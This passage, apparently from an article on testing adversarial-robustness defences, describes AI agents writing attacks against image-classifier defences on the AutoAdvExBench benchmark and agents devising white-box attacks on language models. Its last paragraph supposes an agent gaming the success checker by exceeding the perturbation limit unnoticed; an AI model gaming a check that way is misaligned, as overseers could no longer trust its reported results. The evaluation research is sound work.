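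Talluri also cites an attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Its designers had noticed that one part of the loss can dominate the gradient and steer an attack in a poor direction. The members of a mean-probability ensemble can cause a similar imbalance, and a standard suite that attacks only the averaged output won't correct it.

### AI agents as evaluators

Unlike a fixed suite of attacks, an AI agent can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. The AutoAdvExBench benchmark measures how well agents do this. Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers for defences and kept 51 implementations they could still run. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which had rewritten them to be easy to analyse. The agent gets the code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and it breaks a defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy.

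The March 2025 version of the benchmark recorded where agents got stuck. The best model on research code ran 31 of the 51 defences in the required form, obtained a gradient for 22, and produced a working single-step attack for 13 and a successful iterative attack for 11. When a gradient existed but pointed in useless directions, the model never found the right remedy. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacks.

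The best success rates were higher in the version that Carlini and colleagues published in July 2025. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the defences in research code and 79% of the course versions, while several agents together broke 37% and 87%, respectively. Current agents can probably do better.

The defences that the agents didn't break aren't necessarily robust. If an ensemble has a clean accuracy of 90% and a claimed robust accuracy of 80%, an attack that lowers its accuracy to 46% disproves the claim but doesn't count as a break. A perfect score may also be impossible, because the benchmark includes some adversarial training, which can make a defence robust.

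Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. That still largely holds for fixed attack suites, but agents now do part of this work without human help. They can also invent attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

AI agents are well suited to searching for attacks because a program can check whether each attack succeeded. But an agent searching for the lowest accuracy may also exploit a flaw in that program, for example by exceeding the perturbation limit without being caught. Its successful attacks therefore need the same separate check as a person's.
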